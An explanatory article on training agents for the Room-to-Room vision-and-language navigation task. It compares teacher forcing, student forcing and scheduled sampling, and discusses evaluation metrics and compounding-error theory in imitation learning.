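# Teacher forcing, student forcing and reinforcement learning in instruction-following navigation

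## What is the agent asked to do, and what does it learn from?

Vision-and-language navigation is a research task in which a computer program, the agent, must follow directions in ordinary language through a building, using what its camera shows. The building is usually a simulation made from photographs of a real one, and in the harder tests the agent has never been inside it. The agent has no map and no coordinates for the goal. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) named the task and introduced its first dataset from real buildings, Room-to-Room (R2R). One example directs the agent upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, then right at the end of a hallway, to wait by some moose antlers on the wall.

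Directions like these specify both a route and a place to stop, and an agent can reach the stopping place without following the route. Much of the research since 2017 bears on this difference. Some kinds of training seem to produce agents that follow the route, while others seem to produce agents that only reach the destination.

### The building as a graph

The R2R simulator uses Matterport3D, which has 10,800 panoramic views of 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. Each panorama was taken from a fixed position called a viewpoint, and neighbouring viewpoints are about 2.25 m apart on average. Anderson and colleagues connected the viewpoints in a graph. They computed which pairs had no obstacle between them, deleted links longer than 5 m, and corrected the result by hand because the 3D scans had missed things like windows and mirrors. The average building has 117 viewpoints,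 each with about four neighbours. The graph records the length of each link in metres, so a program can find the shortest path between any two viewpoints.

The agent stands at one viewpoint at a time. When it picks a neighbouring viewpoint, the simulator places it there instantly, so the move cannot fail. An episode begins with an instruction and a starting viewpoint and ends when the agent chooses the "stop" action. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group on navigation research recommended this action for navigation tasks in general, because without it an agent could pass the goal by chance and get credit for a place it never recognised.

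The first R2R agent had six moves: turn the camera left, right, up or down by 30 degrees, go forward, and stop. To "turn left and go towards the sofa", it had to make several small turns until the sofa was in the middle of its view. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with a panoramic version, in which the agent sees the full 360-degree view, divided into 36 directions, and picks either a neighbouring viewpoint or "stop". The choice between the two designs is still open for large vision-language models (networks trained on images and text together), and *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares them there. The examples below use the panoramic version because the agent then makes only one decision at each viewpoint.

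The graph makes the task easier than real walking. Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), in a survey also called *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, list its assumptions: the agent knows exactly where it is, always reaches the place it chose, and has a list of the places it can go next. Later researchers therefore moved the R2R routes into a simulator with continuous movement, where the agent turns and steps forward in small amounts. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) still uses that version, with 1,839 test episodes in buildings absent from training. Simulated results can still overstate how well an agent performs in the real world. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested current systems on a physical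 robot, and one system's success rate fell from 61% in simulation to 22%.

### The policy and its loss

At each viewpoint, the agent chooses its next move using a trained model called the policy. The policy, written π(a | h, I), takes the instruction I and the history h of views and moves so far, and returns a probability for each available move a. The history is necessary because the current view alone does not show how much of the instruction the agent has already carried out. For example, an agent told to "turn left at the hallway" must be able to tell whether it has already turned.

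Anderson and colleagues built their policy from two recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item and keep a running memory. The first processes the words of the instruction, and the second produces the moves. At each step, the second network receives the previous move and features of the current image, weights the words of the instruction by their relevance, and computes a score for each possible move. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In tests, the agent always takes the most probable move.

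Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was. For a labelled move the usual number is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the correct move:

loss = −log π(a* | h, I), where a* is the correct move.

Suppose the agent stands in a doorway and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to entering the kitchen, 0.3 to entering the hallway and 0.1 to stopping. If the correct move is the hallway, the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20 (with natural logarithms). The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. This raises the hallway's probability and lowers the combined probability of the other two, since the three sum to one. If the hallway's probability reached 0.8, the loss would be 0.22, and at 1 it would be zero. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss, such as 4.6 if the policy had given the hallway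 only 0.01.

The losses along a route add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole correct sequence. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct choice at each step of a route with five moves and a stop, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9 to the sixth power, about 0.53, and the total loss is about 0.63. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the correct choices, so two wrong neighbours count alike, even if one leads to the goal by a different corridor and the other leads down to the cellar.

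All this assumes that the correct move is known. In R2R, a program supplies it as the next step on the shortest path from the agent's current position to the goal.

### What R2R contains

To make the R2R dataset, Anderson and colleagues sampled pairs of start and goal locations, mostly in different rooms, and computed the shortest path between them. They discarded paths shorter than 5 m and paths with fewer than four or more than six links, which left 7,189 paths with an average length of 10 m. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write three instructions for each path, 21,567 in all, with an average of 29 words. Each path is the reference route for its instructions, so every reference route is the shortest path from its start to its goal.

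Of the 90 buildings, 61 are used for both the training set (14,025 instructions) and the "seen" validation set (1,020 new instructions). The "unseen" validation set has 2,349 instructions in 11 other buildings, and the test set has 4,173 instructions in the remaining 18. Results on the unseen validation set are a better guide than those on the seen set to whether an agent has learnt anything it can use in new buildings.

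The paper also reports that workers could view the path as a row of coloured markers and play it as a short animated flight from start to goal. But the written guidance told them to "Focus on the goal, not the path" and said the robot need not follow the marked path exactly. By this standard, directions were good if they brought a first-time visitor to within a few metres of the end.

An episode succeeds if the agent stops less than 3 m from the goal, measured along the graph. This allows an error of about one viewpoint. Every path is at least 5 m long, so an agent that stops immediately always fails. Anderson and colleagues did not score the route itself because, they wrote, many instructions do not specify which path to take.

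That decision was reasonable for the data they had asked for, but it doesn't fit well with how the field later understood R2R. Gu and colleagues class it among tasks in which the agent must strictly follow the instruction to the target. The newer survey by Wang and colleagues lists its goal type as a point to reach, and notes a "shortest path bias". Both descriptions are partly right. Workers who had just watched a route tended to describe its turns and landmarks, whatever the guidance said about the goal. The instructions therefore contain a lot of information about the route, but the original score does not depend on whether the agent used it.

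A baseline that faces a random direction and then makes five forward moves succeeds in 13.2% of test episodes, well above zero because R2R paths are all about that long. People who followed the same instructions in the simulator succeeded in 86.4% of episodes, measured on a third of the test set. Trained agents have since closed most of this gap. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports success rates of 77% in the unseen validation buildings and 74% on the test set.

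### Success rate and SPL

Success rate, or SR, is the share of episodes that end in success. An agent could raise it by wandering through the building until it happened upon the right spot, so the working group of 2018 proposed a measure that also counts the distance. They called it SPL, for success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

The sum runs over N episodes. For each one, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the shortest distance from start to goal, and p is the distance the agent walked. The fraction can never exceed 1. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds half the time and walks twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.25.

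Anderson, Chang and colleagues were considering tasks in which the agent must reach a goal, such as going to a point or finding a kind of object or room. They mention language as one way to specify the point. A detour is a waste in these tasks, but a person who gives directions may want the agent to take it.

### Six viewpoints in a ring

A small invented building illustrates the difference. Its corridor forms a closed ring around a courtyard, with six viewpoints numbered 0 to 5. Each viewpoint is 4 m from the next, and 5 is next to 0. The agent starts at 0. The instruction describes the long way round, through 1, 2, 3 and 4, and ends with a stop at 5, beside a lift. That walk is 20 m long, while the shortest distance from 0 to 5 is 4 m.

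| Walk | Distance walked | Distance from goal at the end | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, stop | 4 m | 0 m | yes | 1.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, stop | 20 m | 0 m | yes | 0.2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, stop | 16 m | 4 m | no | 0 |
| stop at 0 | 0 m | 4 m | no | 0 |

The first agent takes the shortcut and the second follows the instruction. Both have the same SR, but SPL is 4/4 for the shortcut and 4/20 for the walk that follows the instruction. An agent that took the shortcut in one episode out of four and failed the other three would average an SPL of 0.25, which is higher than the second agent's 0.2. The third agent covers 16 of the 20 described metres but fails, so it scores zero, as would an agent that never moved.

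The shortcut agent also needs very little of the instruction. If the instruction ends with "stop beside the lift" and the lift is visible from viewpoint 0, the agent can ignore the rest.

This ring could not occur in R2R, because its start and goal are too close together (one link, 4 m) to pass the R2R filter and its reference route is far from the shortest. On a real R2R route, the faithful walk is a shortest walk and has an SPL of 1.0, so the conflict doesn't show. It appears when routes bend back on themselves. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) joins R2R paths into longer, more winding ones and gives an example much like the ring, in which SPL is 1.0 for an agent that heads straight for the goal and 0.17 for one that keeps close to the described route. It also gives search and rescue as a case where the route matters, because the direct way might take a robot through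 the part of the building most likely to collapse.

### Three things to learn from

An agent can learn from correct moves or from rewards. In teacher forcing, the training program moves the agent along the reference route whatever it predicts, and the loss at each viewpoint depends on the probability the agent gave to the correct next step. In student forcing, the agent follows its own sampled moves and receives the correct move as a label at each place it reaches. In reinforcement learning, the agent completes a whole walk by its own choices, called a rollout, and receives numerical rewards instead of labels, based on where it ended up or how it got there.

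## What goes wrong when training shows only correct routes?

Teacher forcing needs nothing beyond instructions and their reference routes. One pass through a training example goes like this:

1. The program places the agent at the start of the route with an empty memory.
2. The policy receives the instruction, the current view and the previous move, and returns a probability for each available move.
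3. The program looks up the correct move, which is the next step on the reference route, or "stop" at its end. It adds the cross-entropy loss for that move to a running total.
4. The program makes the correct move, whatever the policy preferred, and records it as the previous move.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the route ends. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the total.

In the earlier doorway example, the policy prefers the kitchen to the correct hallway. The program adds the loss and then moves the agent to the hallway anyway, so the agent never enters the kitchen while training on this instruction, however much the policy favours it.

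The term "teacher forcing" comes from research on recurrent networks. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a way to train such networks while they run. In a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they use the term for a trick that they say was already common, which is to replace a unit's actual output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", in all later computation. It works like a teacher who corrects part one of an exam question before the student starts part two, so that a mistake in part one doesn't carry over. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how to learn from an expert's demonstrations, call the same procedure behavioural cloning.

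### Inputs that training never contained

During testing, nothing returns the agent to the correct route after a mistake. If it wrongly enters a kitchen, its next input is a view of the kitchen and a record of having gone there. Training never paired that input with that instruction, but the softmax function returns probabilities for any input, so the agent still chooses an action and continues.

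Researchers who train networks to generate text encountered this problem early. A language model learns to predict each word from the correct words before it, but when it generates text, it has only its own earlier words. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called this mismatch exposure bias. Because the model is never exposed to its own predictions in training, its errors accumulate as it generates. The corresponding term in imitation learning is covariate shift, in which the inputs (covariates) a model receives change but the right answer for each input stays the same. The usual example is a driving policy cloned from an expert's recordings. If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road, it receives views that are rare in those recordings.

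*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) attributes exposure bias to the training method, and so expects changes in training to relieve it. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) instead treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise, pointing out that a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly under teacher forcing. For navigation, the two views are compatible. A policy that always chose correctly on reference routes would never leave them, so its behaviour elsewhere wouldn't matter. Real policies do make mistakes on those routes, and their success then depends on how well they generalise to places and histories that training left out.

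In navigation, a wrong move changes the agent's history, position, next view and available moves. It can also change which parts of the instruction make sense. For example, "turn right when the hallway ends" doesn't help an agent in a kitchen. In translation or image captioning, a wrong word changes the history but not the source sentence or picture. Anderson and colleagues gave this difference as their reason for trying an alternative to teacher forcing. Teacher forcing limits the agent to places on the shortest path, so the distribution of inputs differs between training and testing.

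Unlike a language model that generates text word by word, which normally can't take back a word, an agent in R2R can reverse a wrong move. The R2R graph is undirected, so an agent that has entered the kitchen can walk out again, though it may not do so.

### The compounding-error argument

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed that this assumption fails in imitation learning because the policy's own moves determine its later inputs. From this they derived a bound on regret, the shortfall in total score compared with the expert, that grows with the square of the number of steps.

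Let T be the number of moves in a walk and ε the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits, averaged over the T moves. Each wrong move adds one penalty point. The policy then makes an average of Tε wrong choices per expert route. With 55 small moves (turns and short steps forward) and an error rate of 0.01, that is 0.55 wrong choices.

The average error rate doesn't depend on where along the route the errors fall. In the worst case they all fall on the first move, so the policy starts wrongly on 55% of routes and makes no other mistake on the expert's states. After a wrong start, however, the agent has left those states, so the measured ε doesn't limit how many more mistakes it makes, and it may get all 55 moves wrong. The expected number of wrong moves is then 0.55 × 55, or about 30. In general it is Tε × T, or T²ε.

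If the policy instead has the same error rate of 0.01 on the states it reaches by its own moves, its expected number of wrong moves is Tε, or 0.55, because the rate already covers the states its mistakes lead to. This is the argument for training a learner on its own states. The two methods Ross and Bagnell proposed start with the expert in control and gradually hand over to the learned policy across several episodes. They tested them on a kart-racing game and on Mario Bros.

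If the 1% risk is instead the same at every move, the chance of at least one error in 55 moves is 1 − 0.99⁵⁵, or about 42%. Even if every move after the first error were wrong, the expected number of wrong moves would be about 13, less than half the worst case. Panoramic R2R walks are much shorter, with at most seven decisions, counting the stop.

| Moves (T) | Error rate (ε) | Chance of at least one error | Tε | T²ε |
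|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.01 | 42% | 0.55 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 7% | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.70 | 4.9 |

With seven decisions, the two bounds differ only by a factor of seven, so the panoramic action space may have reduced the problem simply by requiring fewer decisions. However, an agent that errs on one decision in ten would still make at least one mistake on about half of the longest routes.

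The bound describes a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports that a process with only three states is enough to reach it. This requires something like a door that locks behind the agent, so that after one wrong move it fails at every remaining step.

### Counting walks instead of moves

Foster and colleagues nevertheless argue that cloning has a worse reputation than it deserves. Their main result concerns cloning with the log loss, the same cross-entropy loss that R2R agents use. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

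regret ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of expert walks in the training data, R is the largest total reward a walk can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from (the result also extends to infinite sets). The number of moves doesn't appear in the formula.

Their proof compares whole walks. If the agent agrees with the expert at every move, it gets the same reward as the expert. If it disagrees anywhere, it loses at most R. The regret is therefore at most R times the probability of at least one disagreement. Until the first disagreement the agent and the expert make the same walk, so this probability is the same on the expert's walks as on the agent's own, and covariate shift adds nothing to this bound. The rest of the proof shows that training makes the probability small. Minimising the summed log loss selects the policy under which complete expert routes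 are most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far its distribution of walks can be from the expert's, and that limit shrinks as n grows, whatever the length of the walks.

The older analysis bounds the error rate per move and multiplies that bound by the number of moves, which is why its result depends on the length of the route.

The T² penalty doesn't apply to an agent scored by SR or SPL. The figure of 30 in the 55-move example arises because each wrong move loses a point. Success rate gives at most one point for a whole walk, so R is 1, and errors spread evenly over the moves can lower the expected score by no more than 0.42, the chance of making any error. Longer walks still give more chances to err if ε stays fixed, but Foster and colleagues argue that ε need not stay fixed, since a longer demonstration also contains more labelled moves.

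Their result holds under several conditions, and navigation meets some of them:

- **The total reward must not grow with the length of the walk.** SR and SPL both satisfy this. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- **The policy must share its parameters across steps.** A recurrent policy does, because it applies the same weights at every viewpoint. With separate parameters for each step, |Π| grows with length and the penalty returns.
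- **The set of possible policies must contain the expert.** This is the doubtful one for R2R. The expert is a program with the full graph and the goal's location, while the agent has pictures and words. Some instructions probably fit more than one route, since people who followed them failed in about 14% of episodes.
- **Training and test walks must come from the same process.** For new routes in familiar buildings this is reasonable, but not for unseen buildings.

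A rough calculation shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose training could choose among a million policies, with R = 1 and δ = 0.05. With 14,025 independent training walks, the bound on the loss in success rate would be about 0.01, or one percentage point. But the R2R walks come from only 61 buildings. Counting each building as a single draw would raise the bound to 2.3, which is useless because the score can't exceed 1. Real networks can also represent far more than a million policies. The theorem therefore removes a penalty for length but gives little assurance about behaviour in a new building.

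Experts that choose at random between moves are harder to clone. Regret falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and when every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² again in the worst case. This could matter for R2R too, because if an instruction fits two routes, the program's choice between them looks random to an agent that can't see the goal.

Foster and colleagues also tested the effect of length. They trained an expert or took an existing one, then used its demonstrations to train a randomly initialized network of the same design to imitate it. The shared design guarantees that the imitator can represent the expert. On a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, regret hardly rose as the length increased from 50 to 500 steps, and on Beamrider it fell. Regret rose with length on a bracket-closing task, where longer sequences need a more complex policy,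 and rose slightly in a small driving game in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal. The driving game is the closest of these tasks to navigation, although it has no language and a crash ends the run.

They further prove that, when the expert is inside the policy class and the class is otherwise unrestricted, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on log-loss cloning across all problems. That includes DAgger, whose own guarantee depends on how much harm a single error can do. Querying the expert can still help on particular problems. In one of their counterexamples, which has two steps, the expert's first choice is extremely complicated and the correction at the second step is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated choice from many demonstrations, while an interactive learner can get it wrong and learn the easy correction. The same can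 easily happen in a building, where choosing the right door out of five from a vague phrase is hard but backing out of the wrong room is easy.

### Replies from 2025

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the policy class does not contain the expert. This can happen when the expert has information that the learner lacks, which fits the R2R program well. In the paper's examples, the dependence on sequence length returns. The best available policy is close to the expert, but log-loss cloning produces one whose distance from the expert grows in proportion to the length until it reaches its maximum.

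Their result also applies to the obvious remedy, online imitation learning, in which the expert labels the learner's own states. They show that any objective that adds up a loss for each step, including those used in online imitation learning, must in the worst case have an error factor that grows at least in proportion to length. A different kind of estimator avoids this growth, but it requires too much computation to be practical. For a simple family of models, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption. These are also worst-case results, so labels on the agent's own states may still help in R2R, but they carry no general guarantee against compounding errors.

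Theoretical results on compounding error are worse when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. This growth comes from feedback between the system and the slightly wrong policy, and expert data with good coverage avoids it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as more benign when actions are discrete, and the log-loss analysis as unsuited to continuous control, where it would require learning the expert to an infeasible precision.

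Unlike an agent that picks a neighbouring viewpoint from a list, a robot that must output a heading and a speed is not on the benign side of this divide. This is another reason to be cautious about applying conclusions from the R2R graph to physical robots.

### When can an agent recover?

An agent recovers from a mistake only if the building's layout makes recovery possible and the policy chooses the right moves.

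Foster and colleagues' version of the recoverability parameter is the largest drop in expected score that one wrong move can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. By this standard, most wrong moves in the R2R graph do little damage. If the agent enters a wrong room 2.25 m off a 10 m route, the expert would walk back and finish, for a total path of 14.5 m. The episode would still succeed, but its SPL would fall from 1 to 0.69. The exception is a mistaken "stop", which ends the episode. If the agent is 3 m or more from the goal, it loses the full point, and the expert has no chance to recover it.

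But a cloned policy must act without the expert, and teacher forcing gives it no practice in turning back. It may even train the agent not to turn back. Every R2R reference route is a shortest path, which never visits the same viewpoint twice. So at every decision after the first, the viewpoint the agent has just left is a neighbour but never the correct choice. Updates that make the correct move more likely tend to make going back less likely. A policy that never went back the way it came could fit all the training data. The agent's previous move was also always correct during training, so learning to detect mistakes would not have lowered the loss.

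An agent trained only on correct routes should still recover from some errors. In the six-move version of R2R, an agent that turns 30 degrees too far still has the right doorway near the edge of its view, much like an agent in another episode that must turn slightly to line up with a door. Errors on most of the 55 small moves in the example are probably this easy to correct, which is another reason to doubt that one error leads to 55.

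Larger errors can also take the agent somewhere familiar. The training instructions describe about 4,675 paths in 61 buildings, or about 77 per building. Each path has about six viewpoints and an average building has 117, so a typical viewpoint lies on roughly four training paths. An agent that strays in one of these buildings is therefore often at a place that training covered with a different instruction. If the policy compares the instruction with what is in view, it may see a landmark from the instruction, such as a piano, through another door and carry on from there. If it has mostly learnt which move tends to follow which, the same wrong turn could ruin the rest of the walk.

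This kind of luck is least likely when the agent has left the part of the building that the instruction describes, because no remaining phrase matches anything in view. If it has wrongly gone downstairs, for example, the only useful move is back up, which no reference route would have shown it. Recurrent memory can make things worse, because a network that has mistaken another piece of furniture for the piano bases its later choices on a false record of how much of the instruction is done. In an unseen building, the views are unfamiliar even on the correct route, so the agent has to cope with them as well as its own errors.

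## Does it help to train the agent on its own mistakes?

Anderson and colleagues tried to supply the missing practice with student forcing, in which the agent walks by its own choices during training. One pass through a training example begins as in teacher forcing, with the agent at the start of the route and a probability for each available move. It then continues differently:

1. The program finds the shortest path from the agent's current position to the goal. The first step of that path is the correct move, or "stop" if the agent is already at the goal. The program adds the loss for that move to the running total.
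2. The program draws a move at random according to the policy's probabilities, makes that move, and records it as the previous move.
3. The policy returns new probabilities at the place the agent has reached, and steps 1 and 2 repeat until the agent draws "stop" or runs out of moves. The program then adjusts the weights.

In the doorway example, student forcing and teacher forcing have the same first label and the same first loss. Teacher forcing then moves the agent to the hallway. Under student forcing, the agent enters the kitchen in six passes out of ten, and the label there is the move back out, which no reference route contains. In three passes it enters the hallway, and in one it stops in the doorway, which ends the walk.

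While the agent stays on the reference route, student forcing uses the same labels as teacher forcing, because every R2R reference route is a shortest path. Student forcing only changes which places and histories the agent gets labels for.

Student forcing doesn't quite reproduce test conditions, though, because the agent samples its moves in training but always takes the most probable move in a test. An agent that gives the correct move a probability of 0.9 at each of five steps would stay on the route in every test, but it would leave the route in 41% of its training walks.

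### Scheduled sampling

Student forcing is related to scheduled sampling, a method from text generation. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposes it to reduce exposure bias in networks that write captions. At each word during training, the network receives the correct previous word as input with probability ε, and otherwise receives its own prediction of that word.

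With ε at 1, this is teacher forcing. With ε at 0, which the paper calls always sampling, the network sees only its own words. Bengio and colleagues started near 1, since an untrained network produces more or less random words, and lowered ε as training went on. One of their schedules is

ε = k / (k + e^(i/k)),

where i is the number of training steps so far and the constant k sets the pace. With k = 1,000, ε starts at 0.999, reaches one half after about 6,900 steps and is down to 0.04 after 10,000.

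"Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks" trained a captioning network on 75,000 images and scored it on 5,000 others with BLEU-4, which measures how far the output shares short runs of words with captions that people wrote. Teacher forcing scored 28.8. Scheduled sampling, which chooses at random for each word whether to feed the network the correct previous word or its own prediction, scored 30.6. Always feeding the network its own predictions scored only 11.2. Making the random choice once per caption was about as bad, which the paper attributes to consecutive errors reinforcing each other early in training. Replacing the network's predictions in scheduled sampling with words drawn evenly from the dictionary scored 29.2, so some of the gain probably came from having any noise in the inputs.

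Always sampling fails here because the target for each position stays the same whatever words the network has sampled before it. Suppose the reference caption is "a dog sits on a sofa" and the network picks "brown" as its second word. The target for the third word is still "sits", so training now rewards "a brown sits". In the algorithm as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes it, the inputs mix reference words and sampled words, but the loss always uses the reference word for that position. A better target would require knowing the best way to finish a sentence that has already departed from the reference, and no known program can do that for captions.

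For R2R such a program exists, so the label can change with the agent's position. Anderson and colleagues gave this as the reason the results for text need not carry over. In their initial experiments, scheduled sampling did worse than always sampling, the reverse of the captioning result. They published no numbers for this comparison and didn't describe the schedule they tried, so the result is weak evidence against mixing in general.

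### The first comparison on R2R

Anderson and colleagues trained the same recurrent network with teacher forcing and with student forcing, using six moves instead of the panoramic view. Besides success, they reported "oracle" success, which counts an episode if the agent came within 3 m of the goal at any point, even if it didn't stop there.

| Validation buildings | Training | Success | Oracle success | Distance walked |
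|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Teacher forcing | 27.1% | 36.7% | 10.95 m |
| Seen | Student forcing | 38.6% | 52.9% | 11.33 m |
| Unseen | Teacher forcing | 19.6% | 29.1% | 10.67 m |
| Unseen | Student forcing | 21.8% | 28.4% | 8.39 m |

Student forcing raised the success rate over teacher forcing by 11.5 points in buildings from the training set, but by 2.2 points in new buildings, or about 52 of 2,349 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the 2.2-point difference would be about 1.2 points, so the gain in new buildings is only suggestive. The true standard error is probably larger, because the episodes come in threes that share a route and all take place in 11 buildings. An agent that walks in a random direction succeeds in 16.3% of the same episodes, so neither method taught the agent much that it could use in a new building.

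Oracle success, the share of walks that pass near the goal, shows where the student-forced agent's gains came from. In seen buildings, the student-forced agent passed near the goal far more often than the teacher-forced agent, and both stopped correctly in just under three quarters of those walks. In unseen buildings, the student-forced agent passed near the goal slightly less often, but it stopped there in 77% of those walks, compared with 67% for the teacher-forced agent. Its small gain in unseen buildings therefore came from stopping at the right moment, not from better route-finding.

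Anderson and colleagues concluded that student forcing was more effective than teacher forcing, though slower to train because the agent explores more of the building. The conclusion is well supported for buildings seen during training, and most researchers adopted it for some time.

### A return to teacher forcing

Some researchers returned to teacher forcing in 2019. Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, trained a panoramic agent by plain teacher forcing, and it reached a success rate of 43.6% and an SPL of 0.40 in the unseen validation buildings. They had built it on the agent of Fried and colleagues, which used student forcing. *Robust Navigation with Language Pretraining and Stochastic Sampling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) evaluated that older agent without its extra training data and reported a success rate of 32% and an SPL of 0.25 in unseen buildings.

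A gain of more than 11 points would be a strong argument for teacher forcing if nothing else had changed. But Tan and colleagues state in a footnote that they made two modifications. One was to move the agent by the teacher's action. The other was to the network. At each step the agent's recurrent memory is combined with a summary of the words it is attending to, and Tan and colleagues passed this combined vector on to the next step, where Fried and colleagues had passed on the memory alone. An agent that carries forward which part of the instruction it has just used should find it easier to keep its place, however it was trained. They didn't report the effect of each change separately. They also decided when to end training by looking at success in the unseen validation buildings, which flatters the result for those buildings. (Their best agent adds reinforcement learning to this baseline.)

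Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner test in *Are You Looking?*, changing only the training regime. They trained each of two networks, the Speaker-Follower agent of Fried and colleagues and the newer Self-Monitoring agent, with student forcing and with teacher forcing. They repeated this with the visual features set to zero, so that the agent knew only the instruction and the directions it could go in.

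They conclude that student forcing works better in nearly all settings. The exception is the Speaker-Follower agent without vision, and they suggest that following true routes helps that agent learn the geometric shapes of routes and match them to the words. Their conclusion is fair if seen and unseen buildings are counted together. In unseen buildings alone, student forcing did better with the Self-Monitoring network, both with and without vision, and worse with the Speaker-Follower without vision. The two methods tied at 29.0% for the Speaker-Follower with vision.

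That tie bears on the baseline of Tan and colleagues, which is closely related to the sighted Speaker-Follower. Switching the Speaker-Follower to teacher forcing did not improve its results in unseen buildings, so the baseline's gain probably came mostly from the change to the network, or from combining that change with teacher forcing. However, Hu and colleagues chose their final training snapshots by success in seen buildings, and a different choice could have changed their results in unseen ones.

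Two other groups trained the same network both ways. Li and colleagues did this with three language encoders, the part of the network that reads the instruction: a plain recurrent network (LSTM) and the pretrained language models GPT and BERT. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Language-guided Navigation via Cross-Modal Grounding and Alternate Adversarial Learning*, used their own panoramic agent. The table gives success rates in percent for all these comparisons.

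| Agent | Seen, teacher forcing | Seen, student forcing | Unseen, teacher forcing | Unseen, student forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, six moves | 27.1 | 38.6 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, Speaker-Follower | 40.4 | 53.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, Speaker-Follower, no vision | 34.1 | 29.7 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, Self-Monitoring | 44.0 | 62.8 | 32.8 | 40.5 |
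| Hu and colleagues, Self-Monitoring, no vision | 34.3 | 36.1 | 32.2 | 39.7 |
| Li and colleagues, LSTM | 44 | 59 | 42 | 40 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT | 60 | 73 | 49 | 49 |
| Li and colleagues, BERT | 59 | 73 | 51 | 51 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58.6 | 72.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |

Only the two regimes within a row are comparable, since the groups used different networks and data.

In seen buildings, student forcing improved all seven agents with visual input by 11 to 19 points. In unseen buildings, their scores changed by 2.2, 0, 7.7, −2, 0, 0 and 6.2 points. I think student forcing mostly teaches the agent its training buildings.

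The agent's own walks take it to many more labelled places in the 61 training buildings, but what it learns about them is of little use elsewhere. This fits a remark by Anderson and colleagues that success in unseen buildings levelled off early, while further training kept improving results in the familiar ones.

### Early stops, long walks and labels that don't fit

The student-forced agents walked farther than the teacher-forced ones, a difference that success rates don't measure. In the unseen validation buildings, the shortest path averages 9.5 m. Zhang and colleagues' teacher-forced agent walked 9.3 m on average and their student-forced agent 13.6 m. Li and colleagues, using BERT, measured 9.6 m with teacher forcing and 13.1 m with student forcing.

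Zhang and colleagues read the first of these numbers as a sign of early stopping. An R2R path has four to six links, so a policy can predict "stop" fairly well during training by counting its moves. If it has learnt to do that, it will stop after the usual distance even when it has taken a wrong turn. The matching averages don't prove this, because an agent that followed every instruction perfectly would also walk the usual distance. But this agent failed in half its episodes, and in the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, it takes a few steps and stops in the wrong place.

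Student forcing has the opposite fault. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the student-forced agent reaches the goal on its fifth step, but keeps going for five more and ends up in the wrong place. The training labels may be part of the reason. Every training walk ends with a "stop" label under teacher forcing, but under student forcing the agent gets that label only if its own sampled moves bring it to the goal. Everywhere else, the label is to keep walking. Zhang and colleagues themselves blame the lack of complete shortest routes in training, since the agent is told the best next move but is never led along a whole good route.

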